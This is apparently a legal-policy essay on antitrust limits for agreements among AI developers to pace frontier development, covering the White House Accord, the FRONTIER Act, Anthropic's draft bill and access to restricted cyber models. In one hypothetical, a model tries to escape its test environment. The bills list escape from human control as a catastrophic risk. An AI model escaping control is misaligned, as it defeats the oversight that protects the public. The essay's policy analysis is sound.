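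The members would then have to show that the pause was indispensable. The obvious alternative is to publish the test results and let each company decide alone whether to pause. The washing-machine decision supports the members' case, because subscribers, like buyers of washing machines, have little reason to consider harm to strangers. But Hua and Belfield think AI companies must compete on responsible development, since a scandal can seriously damage their business. If they are right, publishing a failed test result might be enough to make A wait, unless A's own records showed otherwise.

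It would be harder to show that enough competition remained. Efficiency was only one of several things washing machine buyers cared about, but capability is the main reason to pay for a new frontier model. A checkpoint limited to hacking leaves the members free to compete using any model that lacks the dangerous ability or passes the test. A general cap on computation would hold back all their best models, and A, B and C might well fail on this condition alone.

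D and E, which are outside the agreement, pose a problem that the washing-machine makers largely avoided. Every inefficient machine adds a little pollution, so an agreement covering 95 per cent of the market can deliver roughly 95 per cent of the benefit. But a single dangerous model from D might cause the attack that A, B and C had waited in order to prevent. The Commission had little reason to worry about outsiders in 2000, but here it would have to ask how soon D could build a comparable model and whether D would test it.

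The ACCC's test is simpler because it does not require the benefit to reach the members' own customers. The ACCC could compare the whole €500 million with the €240 million and any other harm to competition. But the infant formula decision suggests that it would closely examine the limit's coverage. If D is about to release a similar model, the limit might reduce the chance of an attack by only 0.4 percentage points, which would lower the benefit to €200 million. If customers can switch to D, the cost would fall too, though perhaps not by as much.

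The ACCC would also look for products that the limit does not cover. Suppose A, B and C hold back new models but keep improving the hacking tools they supply with their old ones. The old models could become just as dangerous as the new ones, and the agreement would have a gap much like the one for toddler milk. The ACCC could make covering these tools a condition of approval.

Both reviews were slow. The Commission spent 27 months on washing machines, and the ACCC spent more than ten months on infant formula. A developer that expects a new danger within a year could not wait that long. Temporary protection would help, but the ACCC granted it in the infant formula case nearly five months after the application, when the old authorisation was about to expire.

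### Putting a value on a smaller chance of catastrophe

In this example the limit is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of an attack by at least 0.48 percentage points (€240 million divided by €50 billion). No evaluator can measure such a risk finely enough to distinguish a reduction of 0.6 points, which would pass this test, from one of 0.4, which would fail.

Washing machines were much easier for the Commission to assess. Engineers could measure how much electricity a machine used and estimate the pollution from generating it. The value of a tonne of carbon dioxide was debatable, but the benefits were so much larger than the costs that the Commission could have overestimated the benefits several times and still reached the same answer. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by a much larger factor.

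If the possible harm is large enough, the calculation stops being useful. For a catastrophe that would cost €10 trillion, the same two-month delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 0.0024 percentage points. A regulator that accepted such figures would have little reason to refuse any limit, even a long one that mostly saves the members money. But if it dismissed them all as speculation, it would refuse even a pause that followed an alarming test result.

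Competition regulators can judge some parts of the problem. They regularly predict how customers and rivals will react to a merger, so they could judge whether subscribers would switch to D, or whether A, B and C had chosen to pause for six months because that was cheaper for them than pausing for two. They have no particular skill in judging whether a model could break into a bank. But the ACCC did not have to become an expert on breastfeeding, because it had the independent review and submissions from doctors, midwives and dietitians. A regulator considering an AI limit could ask a public body that tests models whether A's model has the dangerous ability, whether the agreed test would detect it, and how long a repair would take. These questions are easier to answer than how likely a catastrophe is.

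The regulator would still have to decide how much delay the public should accept to avoid a small chance of enormous harm. That is a political choice that elected legislators should probably make. They could, for example, allow a pause of up to three months when a model fails a test for a listed capability. The regulator would then check that the model had really failed, that a shorter pause would not be enough, and that the members of the agreement had not added restrictions of their own. It could do this competently for a checkpoint, but a general cap on the pace of development has no failed test to check, so the regulator would have to decide for itself how fast AI should advance.

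## Limits set or brokered by government

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and the president's signature does not exempt them from competition law. A bill in the House of Representatives and a draft that Anthropic circulated in October would instead let public authorities stop a dangerous model, whether or not its developer had agreed to anything.

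### What the Accord commits its signatories to

Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for SpaceXAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not on the list.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four commitments each company made. Each company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of reports and make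 sure that the company fixes any problems. The outside evaluator resembles the embedded evaluators Amodei wanted, but a company could probably meet the commitment to outside checks with an occasional audit.

No public official has to check that the companies comply. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as a deceptive practice, as it has when companies broke their privacy policies, but it would be enforcing consumer law, not the Accord.

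The text has one sentence on coordination, which says that the companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the alleged agreement to slow down. None of the four commitments limits training or release dates, or protects the companies from such suits. The text also starts from the principle that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is closer to the position of the *Buist* plaintiffs than to Amodei's.

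On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; and senior officials from the War Department and the government's personnel office. They have until early February 2027, 120 days from the announcement, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Their task does not include auditing the signatories.

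It is therefore hard to tell what difference the Accord had made by December. Before they signed, Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators. Meta is a better test of the Accord's effect, because it had not endorsed Amodei's plan. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but they set no date for doing so.

### When government involvement protects competitors

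Companies may break federal law even by doing something the president has publicly approved. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the oil case behind the per se rule. In the mid-1930s, small refiners in the Midwest were selling surplus petrol very cheaply. The large oil companies each chose one or more of these refiners and bought their surplus to raise the market price. In their defence, the companies pointed out that federal officials had known about the buying programme and encouraged it.

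The Court held that officials who had "winked at" the programme could not make it legal. The National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era emergency law, set out how companies could obtain antitrust immunity, and the oil companies had not followed that procedure. A president's signature is much stronger approval than those officials gave, but no statute lets a president grant antitrust immunity by signing a one-page accord. A voluntary agreement under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could have given the AI companies a defence, but only after the public meetings and official findings the law requires.

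The signature still has some practical value, because a Justice Department that answers to Trump is unlikely to sue over meetings he has endorsed. Subscribers, states and a later administration could still sue, as they could after a business review letter. They could also prove an agreement more easily than the *Buist* plaintiffs, who have to infer one from social media posts. But the signatories' written agreement covers only safety controls and meetings, so a plaintiff would still have to show that the signatories had agreed on something harmful.

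Informal encouragement offers even less legal protection. On 13 September David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Amodei and Altman to pace the frontier, since their companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In his post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended, but he also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". His advice is legally sound for a company that slows down alone. But *Socony-Vacuum* suggests that his post would have been no defence if the two companies had taken him literally and signed a joint promise.

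Companies have far more protection when they ask the government to act. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign for laws against long-distance lorries. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, although the railways wanted to damage their competitors and had disguised their part in it. *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying executive officials, so developers may jointly ask Congress for a cap on training or the president for an accord.

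This protection, usually called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, would probably not cover the standards the signatories write at their meetings. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost 394 to 390. The steel makers argued that this was lobbying, because state and local governments routinely turned the code into law. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was private and its members included companies with a financial interest in the result.

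Suppose the Accord's signatories agree that nobody should release a frontier model until an auditor has examined it for three months. If they ask Congress to make this a law and it does, nobody can sue them for asking or for the delays the law causes. A subscriber could still sue over delays that the private standard caused before then.

State governments, unlike the president, can impose some limits that would very likely break antitrust law if competitors agreed to them privately. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), California had supported the price of raisins by letting growers freely sell only 30 per cent of their crop. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid a state from imposing this restriction, even though California sent at least 90 per cent of its raisins outside the state.

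The Court later confirmed that a state cannot simply give private companies permission to break the Sherman Act. California also required wine producers to file resale prices, which dealers then had to charge, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Court ruled that this "gauzy cloak of state involvement" did not protect what was essentially private price-fixing. To shield companies from the Act, a state must clearly express a policy of replacing competition and actively supervise what the companies do.

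The *Parker* doctrine protects state policy, so it does not cover a federal accord. The Accord would also fail the *Midcal* test, since no legislature has chosen to replace competition and no official reviews the signatories' standards. The state lawmakers who urged developers in September to agree on pacing had not passed a law to that effect either. But New York or California could conceivably pass one. Such a law might let A, B and C adopt a capability checkpoint if a state agency approved each test and reviewed each pause. Under *Parker*, the protection would probably hold even if the resulting delay affected customers in other states. Developers would still face arguments that one state was regulating the whole country's AI, and Congress could override the law.

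Federal regulation sometimes displaces antitrust law even when Congress has not said so. In *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007), investors accused ten leading investment banks of conspiring to inflate the price of newly issued shares. The Supreme Court threw out the case because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise the banks' conduct and was using it, and because antitrust courts might have punished conduct that the Commission meant to allow. Courts are reluctant to find that regulation displaces antitrust law, and do so only where the two clearly conflict.

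No such conflict exists under the Accord, because there is no regulator and no binding rule. Developers would have a much better argument if Congress told an agency to regulate the pace of AI and supervise their meetings about it. Even then, they would be relying on a judge to infer an exemption, which is much worse than having Congress write one.

### Two proposals for stopping a model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic's draft bill became public on 16 October, when Politico reported that the company was quietly showing it to lawmakers. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a third bill (The News International,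 *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and Anthropic's draft bill differ mainly in who can stop a model. The *FRONTIER Act* gives that power to the Secretary of Commerce, and a court reviews the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department has to persuade a judge first, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

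| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
| Required finding | An imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
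| Source of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; escape from human control | A biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control |
| What can be stopped | Development, release or internal use | Release or internal use |
| Who can be stopped | Any developer that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | In Anthropic's June framework, developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending |

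The size limits in the last column come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and the draft bill may have changed them.

Suppose an outside verifier at developer A finds on a Monday that A's newest model can shut down power grids and has tried to escape its test environment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must tell the Secretary by Thursday. The Secretary can issue a provisional order at once, and need not warn developer A first if the danger is too urgent. Developer A then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to decide. The provisional order expires within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary must make a new finding each time to renew a final order.

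A could not normally challenge the provisional order in court, so it might have to stop work for six weeks before a judge considered whether the Secretary was right. The judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Under Anthropic's draft, the verifier would also have to report within 72 hours, but A could keep using the model until A decided to stop or a judge ordered it to. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objects that officials would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not defer to their view. The judge would also have to consider the harm to A. His criticism appears in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

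Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to courts' emergency powers over unsafe workplaces. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that a workplace accident does limited damage, whereas a model that escapes may be impossible to recall. This is a strong reason to stop a model before holding a hearing when there is credible evidence of an escape, but a weaker reason to make the developer wait weeks for a judge afterwards, since a quick hearing would add little danger once the model has stopped.

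Anthropic had some reason to distrust officials. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February. On 12 June, US export controls forced it to cut off access to two of its models, which remained unavailable until 1 July. Both proposals would limit such improvised interventions. The FRONTIER Act would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign buyer, might still be able to use export controls.

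The proposals also differ in how they treat smaller developers. Suppose a developer, D, spends $600 million a year on research, has little revenue, and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary could stop that model under the FRONTIER Act, but D would fall outside Anthropic's June framework. Even so, the Act requires only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier, so the Secretary would depend on D to report its own incidents. The advocacy group ARI complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations either.

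Another weakness is that officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but could not lower it. If better methods let D build an equally dangerous model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, the Secretary would have no power over that model until Congress changed the law.

### How far a mandate replaces an agreement

Neither proposal would set a pace for the whole industry. An emergency order names a developer and one or more of its models. If the Secretary stops one developer's model, its rivals can continue with theirs unless they receive orders too. A developer willing to slow down only if its rivals did would therefore get little assurance that they would.

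Suppose developer A finds a dangerous capability in its own model and stops training. Its main fear is that developer D will release a similar model a month later. Under the FRONTIER Act, A could take its evidence to the Secretary and ask for an order against D. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would generally protect that request, but the Secretary could act only if the danger from D's model was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies correct weaknesses earlier.

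The July attack on Hugging Face shows why imminence matters. thezvi argues that an incident of that kind would not trigger anything under thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and the damage it did was below both. But the FRONTIER Act's emergency power depends on the risk of future harm, so an official could treat an incident that did fairly little damage as evidence that the next one would be much worse. The official would have to argue that the next one was imminent, and reasonable people could easily disagree about that.

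A statutory speed limit, such as the waiting period of at least 60 days that Amodei wants from Congress, would do much more because it would bind every frontier developer. Anthropic's draft did not include one, but Cimino said in October that in the coming months the company would explore policies for adjusting the industry's pace.

Developers would probably still make some agreements among themselves. If A, B and C thought 60 days was too short and promised one another to wait 90, the law would protect the first 60 days but not the other 30. Developers would also have to devise tests for their models, because few legislators can design a test for hacking ability. The FRONTIER Act asks large developers to explain how their safety plans incorporate widely accepted industry methods. This gives companies a reason to write such methods together, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section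 Summary* (2026) includes no antitrust exemption for doing so. Open tests would usually be lawful, but *Allied Tube* would apply if the largest developers rigged them.

### Who may decide how fast to go

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that decisions about the pace of AI "should be made through democratic processes" and with a good understanding of what frontier models can do. The argument for this is that a dangerous model can harm people who never bought it and have no practical way to avoid the risk. Deciding how much danger they should accept in return for better medicine or cheaper software is a matter of values as well as engineering. Those who impose a risk on the public should be accountable to it, and voters can remove a legislator but not the chief executive of Anthropic. On this view, only a public body may decide how fast the technology advances.

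This argument against letting A, B and C choose their own speed limit is just as good an argument against letting them race. If private companies have no right to impose a delay on the public, it is hard to see why they have a right to impose a catastrophe. A defender of the status quo might reply that Congress has already chosen by passing the Sherman Act, which requires companies to compete unless Congress says otherwise. The Supreme Court said roughly this in *Professional Engineers*. But Congress passed the Act in 1890 to deal with railways and oil trusts, so it is weak evidence that voters today want AI to advance as fast as competition will drive it.

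The most obvious objection is that legislatures are slow. In September, Obernolte said of his own AI bills, "It is a frustratingly slow process." *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a vote possible in December. If Congress had passed the act on 1 January 2027, officials would have had until the end of June to write the main rules. Large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their safety plans, by which time Amodei's six to twelve months would have run out.

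Passing laws is slow, but other public decisions need not be. The Secretary could use the emergency power without waiting for the new rules, and an order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Congress can decide once which dangers justify a pause and for how long, and leave an official to apply that decision in an afternoon. The argument from speed therefore supports a temporary agreement between developers while Congress is still deciding, but not leaving the decision with them permanently.

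Companies also know more about their models than officials do. OpenAI points out that the government has expertise too, including classified intelligence and knowledge of biological and nuclear weapons that no company can match. A sensible decision needs both kinds of expertise, and the FRONTIER Act tries to combine them by having licensed verifiers inside the largest companies report to the Commerce Department. But the verifiers must judge whether precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill therefore gives private organisations, at least in the first instance, much of the value judgement that the democratic argument reserves for the public.

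Regulators may also come to serve the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic's draft is easy to criticise on these grounds because the company wrote rules for itself. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft "pretty reasonable" but objected that the government would not license the evaluators. Developers could then choose the cheapest and least demanding one.

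Even evaluators who take no money from developers can have close ties to them. METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy. The American Conservative notes that Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would have to demonstrate their independence and report who funds them, and could lose their licence for missing a serious danger. But the bill would protect them from nearly all lawsuits after a catastrophe, which would remove a reason to be careful.

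Regulatory capture is a serious objection to badly designed regulation, but it does not strengthen the case for a private agreement. A company can bend a rule in its favour more easily when it writes the rule itself than when it has to persuade officials while rivals and journalists can object.

The hardest objection in 2026 was that the executive did not want a slowdown. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", and later attributed calls to slow down to "negative forces". Under both proposals, only the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, could begin the process of stopping a model. A president who sees no danger might never use the power, and one with a grudge might use it against a particular company. Bullock thinks the risk of a grudge could justify weakening the emergency power, although he considers Anthropic's draft too weak. Requiring a judge's approval protects a company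 from a grudge, but it doesn't help if the department refuses to seek that approval.

Voters elected Trump, so his refusal to impose a limit is arguably a democratic decision too. It does not oblige developers to race, and each can still slow down alone. But it makes a joint limit harder to justify on democratic grounds, because the companies would be agreeing to something that an elected government had considered and rejected.

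Congress could reduce the dependence on one department by also letting state attorneys general ask a court to stop a model. Eight states had already tried something similar under existing law, suing OpenAI to stop it from further testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Calvin thought Anthropic's draft would prevent states from enforcing such an order, and Cimino later said the company would revise its wording to preserve a larger role for the states. The FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable state laws in place, so a suit based on them could probably continue. However, the judge's ruling might still set the pace of AI development for the whole country, including the 42 states that had not joined the suit.

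## When members' rules shut out other firms

Companies that agree on a limit usually also have to agree on tests, pass marks and rules about who may use what. These requirements can hurt firms that never signed the agreement. American courts have dealt with this problem mainly in cases about safety standards for products such as electrical tubing and gas heaters.

### A vote on plastic tubing

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel makers packed a standards meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose members include manufacturers, insurers, trade unions and firefighters. The association publishes the National Electrical Code, which governments, insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories rely on. A builder therefore has good reason to avoid a product that the Code does not approve, even where the law allows it.

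In 1978 Indian Head asked the association to approve its flexible plastic tubing alongside steel. An expert panel agreed in December 1979, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied, the largest maker of steel tubing, paid the fees and expenses of 155 of the 230 people recruited to vote against it, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* (1986). The proposal lost by four votes, and the association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal. The association revised the Code only every three years, so a narrow defeat could keep a product out for years.

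A jury found that the steel makers had "subverted" the association's consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, or $11.4 million once tripled. The trial judge overturned the verdict under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, reasoning that the association was "akin to a legislature".

The Supreme Court refused that protection because the association was a private body whose members had financial interests. The steel makers had followed its rules, but the Court did not think this was enough. Private standards can help competition only if something stops members with a financial interest from biasing the standards, and the association's rules had let Allied pay for the votes it needed.

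The steel makers may have been right about safety, since there was some evidence that burning plastic tubing could give off toxic fumes. The Justice Department and the FTC accepted in their brief that a company could generally give a standards body accurate technical information about such a problem. Developer A could similarly show a testing body that developer D's model helps people write malware, but it could not pay 155 people to vote that the model is dangerous without legal risk.

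Justice White, who dissented, feared that the threat of liability would discourage frank discussion in bodies like the association. That would be a real loss for AI, because A's engineers may understand the faults in D's model better than anyone outside D. They would need to know they could report a fault without having to defend themselves in court.

### A safety seal and the supply of gas

A safety seal becomes much more powerful when a supplier requires it, because a product without the seal may then be unusable, however safe it is. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a maker of gas heaters alleged that a trade association had refused its seal of approval after competitors influenced the tests, and that two gas distributors had then refused to supply gas for the heaters.

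The lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it without deciding whether the allegations were true. It relied on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), in which a small shop accused a department store of persuading appliance makers not to supply it. The Court had held that such a boycott could be illegal even if the shop was its only victim.

The Court later became less suspicious of companies that exclude a competitor from a joint arrangement. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative expelled an office supplies shop without a hearing. The Court held that the lack of a hearing was not enough to trigger the per se rule. It would not apply the rule unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

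D's case against A, B and C would therefore depend largely on how much it needed their approval. Suppose the three issue a certificate to any model that passes their safety test. If customers treat the certificate as useful information, D can still sell an uncertified model, perhaps at a lower price. But if the companies that rent out AI chips agree to serve only certified developers, D cannot train its next model. Google and Microsoft both develop AI models and rent computing power to other developers, so the firms that write a test could also refuse to supply developers whose models fail it, which would justify the charge of "moat-digging".

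### How a neutral rule can exclude

Members of an agreement to limit AI development can exclude a company with a rule that applies equally to everyone, whereas the steel makers excluded a product by name. For example, a safety test costs roughly the same however many customers a developer has, so requiring one burdens the smallest developers most.

Suppose the members' test costs $30 million per model, each developer tests one model a year, and a subscription costs $20 a month. A has 10 million subscribers and D has 200,000.

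| | A | D |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from subscriptions | $2.4 billion | $48 million |
| Cost of the test per subscriber | $3 | $150 |
| Cost of the test as a share of revenue | 1.25 per cent | 62.5 per cent |

A might even prefer a more expensive test. If the cost doubled to $60 million, D would have to spend more on the test than its subscribers pay it, and would probably leave the market. A would spend an extra $30 million a year, but if D would otherwise have grown enough to make A cut its price by $1 a month, A would avoid losing $120 million a year. A regulator should therefore ask whether the longer test catches dangerous faults that the shorter one misses. If it does, the extra money may be well spent, but if not, the main effect is to remove D.

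A rule can also require something that only established companies have. For example, the members might require evaluators to work inside a guarded data centre that the developer owns. This would make it harder to steal a model, but D could not comply because it rents its computing power. A rule that let D use a data centre rented from a certified provider might protect the model just as well.

The pass mark can matter as much as the cost. Suppose the models of three members, A, B and C, resist 96, 95 and 97 per cent of attempts to misuse them, while the model of an outside firm, D, resists 92 per cent. A pass mark of 95 per cent excludes only D, while a pass mark of 90 per cent admits all four. There may be a good safety reason for choosing 95, but the choice looks suspicious if the members made it after seeing the scores. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that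 helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model clears it, and that a plaintiff need not prove that the company's concern for safety was insincere.

### Who gets access to Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic has already had to decide which companies may use a dangerous model. In April 2026 it chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Instead, it gave the model to members of Project Glasswing, a group formed to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations got access.

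The security reason was that criminals could have used the model to find serious flaws in software. The model had found thousands, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair such flaws before similar models became common, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted would happen within 6 to 12 months. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

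That April, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing could break Section 1. Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller rivals could not, and might still have the advantage when the model became public. CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. Nobody outside knew how Anthropic had decided which companies ran critical infrastructure. Singh thought a court might find a joint refusal to deal, which could be illegal per se, and she worried that 40 powerful companies exchanging technical information in private might compete less.

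Her argument about information is easier to answer. Glasswing's partners share information about vulnerabilities and security practices, which resembles the technical data that the federal agencies approved of firms exchanging in 2014. The exchange would become dangerous if the partners began sharing product plans, as the European carmakers did in their meetings.

The refusal to deal is less clear. Each partner has an agreement with Anthropic, but a company acting alone may generally choose its own customers. A rival browser maker would have a much stronger case if it could show that the partners helped keep it out. Anthropic wrote that it expanded the group in June after "several weeks of close collaboration" with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. If Google had used those discussions to oppose a competitor, the case would look like *Klor's*.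 Nothing Anthropic has published suggests Google did this.

Anthropic's criterion could favour large companies anyway. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in fields such as power, water and healthcare, choosing those where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, because a flaw in a popular browser does more harm than one in a browser that few people use. But it also means the popular browser becomes safer first, which gives customers another reason to choose it.

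Singh recommended that the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The Department could examine how long the exclusive access should last and how to stop partners from using the model to improve their commercial products. Such a review would have been useful, though somewhat late, since Glasswing had already started.

Companies behaved as if access were valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. By then OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them a less restricted version of one of its models. Axios noted that selective access let both companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping them from criminals.

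### From selection to application

In October Anthropic replaced much of this selection with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work because a skill that helps a defender find a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Approved applicants face fewer blocks, under three tiers of access. "Defense Access" is for work such as analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. "Red Team Access" lets organisations simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. "Specialized Access" is for testing the most sensitive systems, such as power grids.

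What a customer can do depends heavily on its tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded with Defense Access, and 34 succeeded with Red Team Access. The test measures attacks, so a company that only wants to repair its own software loses less than these figures suggest, but a firm that sells simulated attacks could hardly compete using the lowest tier.

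The new process answers some of Singh's complaints, whether or not Anthropic intended it to. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each kind of applicant must prove. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, publicly offers testing services, has two testers with suitable certificates, and has done recent work for a client. This second route helps start-ups, which can often hire two qualified people long before they can get an accreditation.

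Existing Glasswing members still have an advantage. They move into the Specialized tier without a new review for the models they already use, while new applicants face a detailed review with the US government that has no target date. Anthropic may also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the company that refused it also decides the new application.

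Some applicants also compete with Anthropic, which sells Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws. Anthropic could gain customers by refusing a rival that offers the same service. If Anthropic acted alone, the rival would probably have to sue under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolisation by a single company. It would need to show that Anthropic had monopoly power or was close to getting it. That is hard to show because OpenAI runs a separate programme, to which a firm that Anthropic refuses can apply.

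The position would change if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a common list of approved customers. They would have a good reason to do so, since the list would stop a criminal caught by one company from moving to the other. But a firm that one of them wrongly rejected would be unable to buy from the other either, and its exclusion would result from an agreement between competitors. Each company should decide alone whom to serve, as with customers caught copying a model.

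Any delay in access can harm outsiders. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher, because the survey covered only some partners. These numbers support giving defenders the model early, but they also suggest how many flaws may have remained in the software of companies still waiting. Some of those companies benefited indirectly, since many use open-source software that Anthropic and its partners helped to repair.

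### Start-ups and open-weight developers

A capability checkpoint can be easier on start-ups because it applies only to models with a listed ability. Suppose a $200,000 quick test shows whether a model can break into banks' networks, and only models that can do so need the full $30 million test. If D makes a model for translating contracts, it pays only for the quick test, which comes to $1 per subscriber. It pays the full price if it makes a powerful hacking model, but that model could cause as much damage as A's.

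A size threshold burdens firms below it even less, because they need no test. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power, for example, would not apply to developers whose models use 10²⁶ operations or fewer. Such a threshold exempts most start-ups that train small models or adapt someone else's. But as training methods improve, some models below the threshold will become dangerous, and members will then worry about outsiders overtaking them.

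Revenue thresholds can also discourage developers from growing. If the full test is compulsory only for developers with revenue above $500 million, D pays nothing at $499 million and $30 million at $501 million. Unless D expected to grow well beyond the threshold, it would be better off staying below it, and customers would lose a competitor just as it was becoming a serious one. The members could avoid this by testing every model that has the dangerous ability and basing the fee on the developer's size.

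A rule can also exclude every open-weight developer without mentioning open weights. These developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Suppose E is one of them, and the members require every certified developer to monitor its users and be able to withdraw a model within a day. A can do both because its models run on computers it controls, but E can do neither because thousands of people already have copies of its models.

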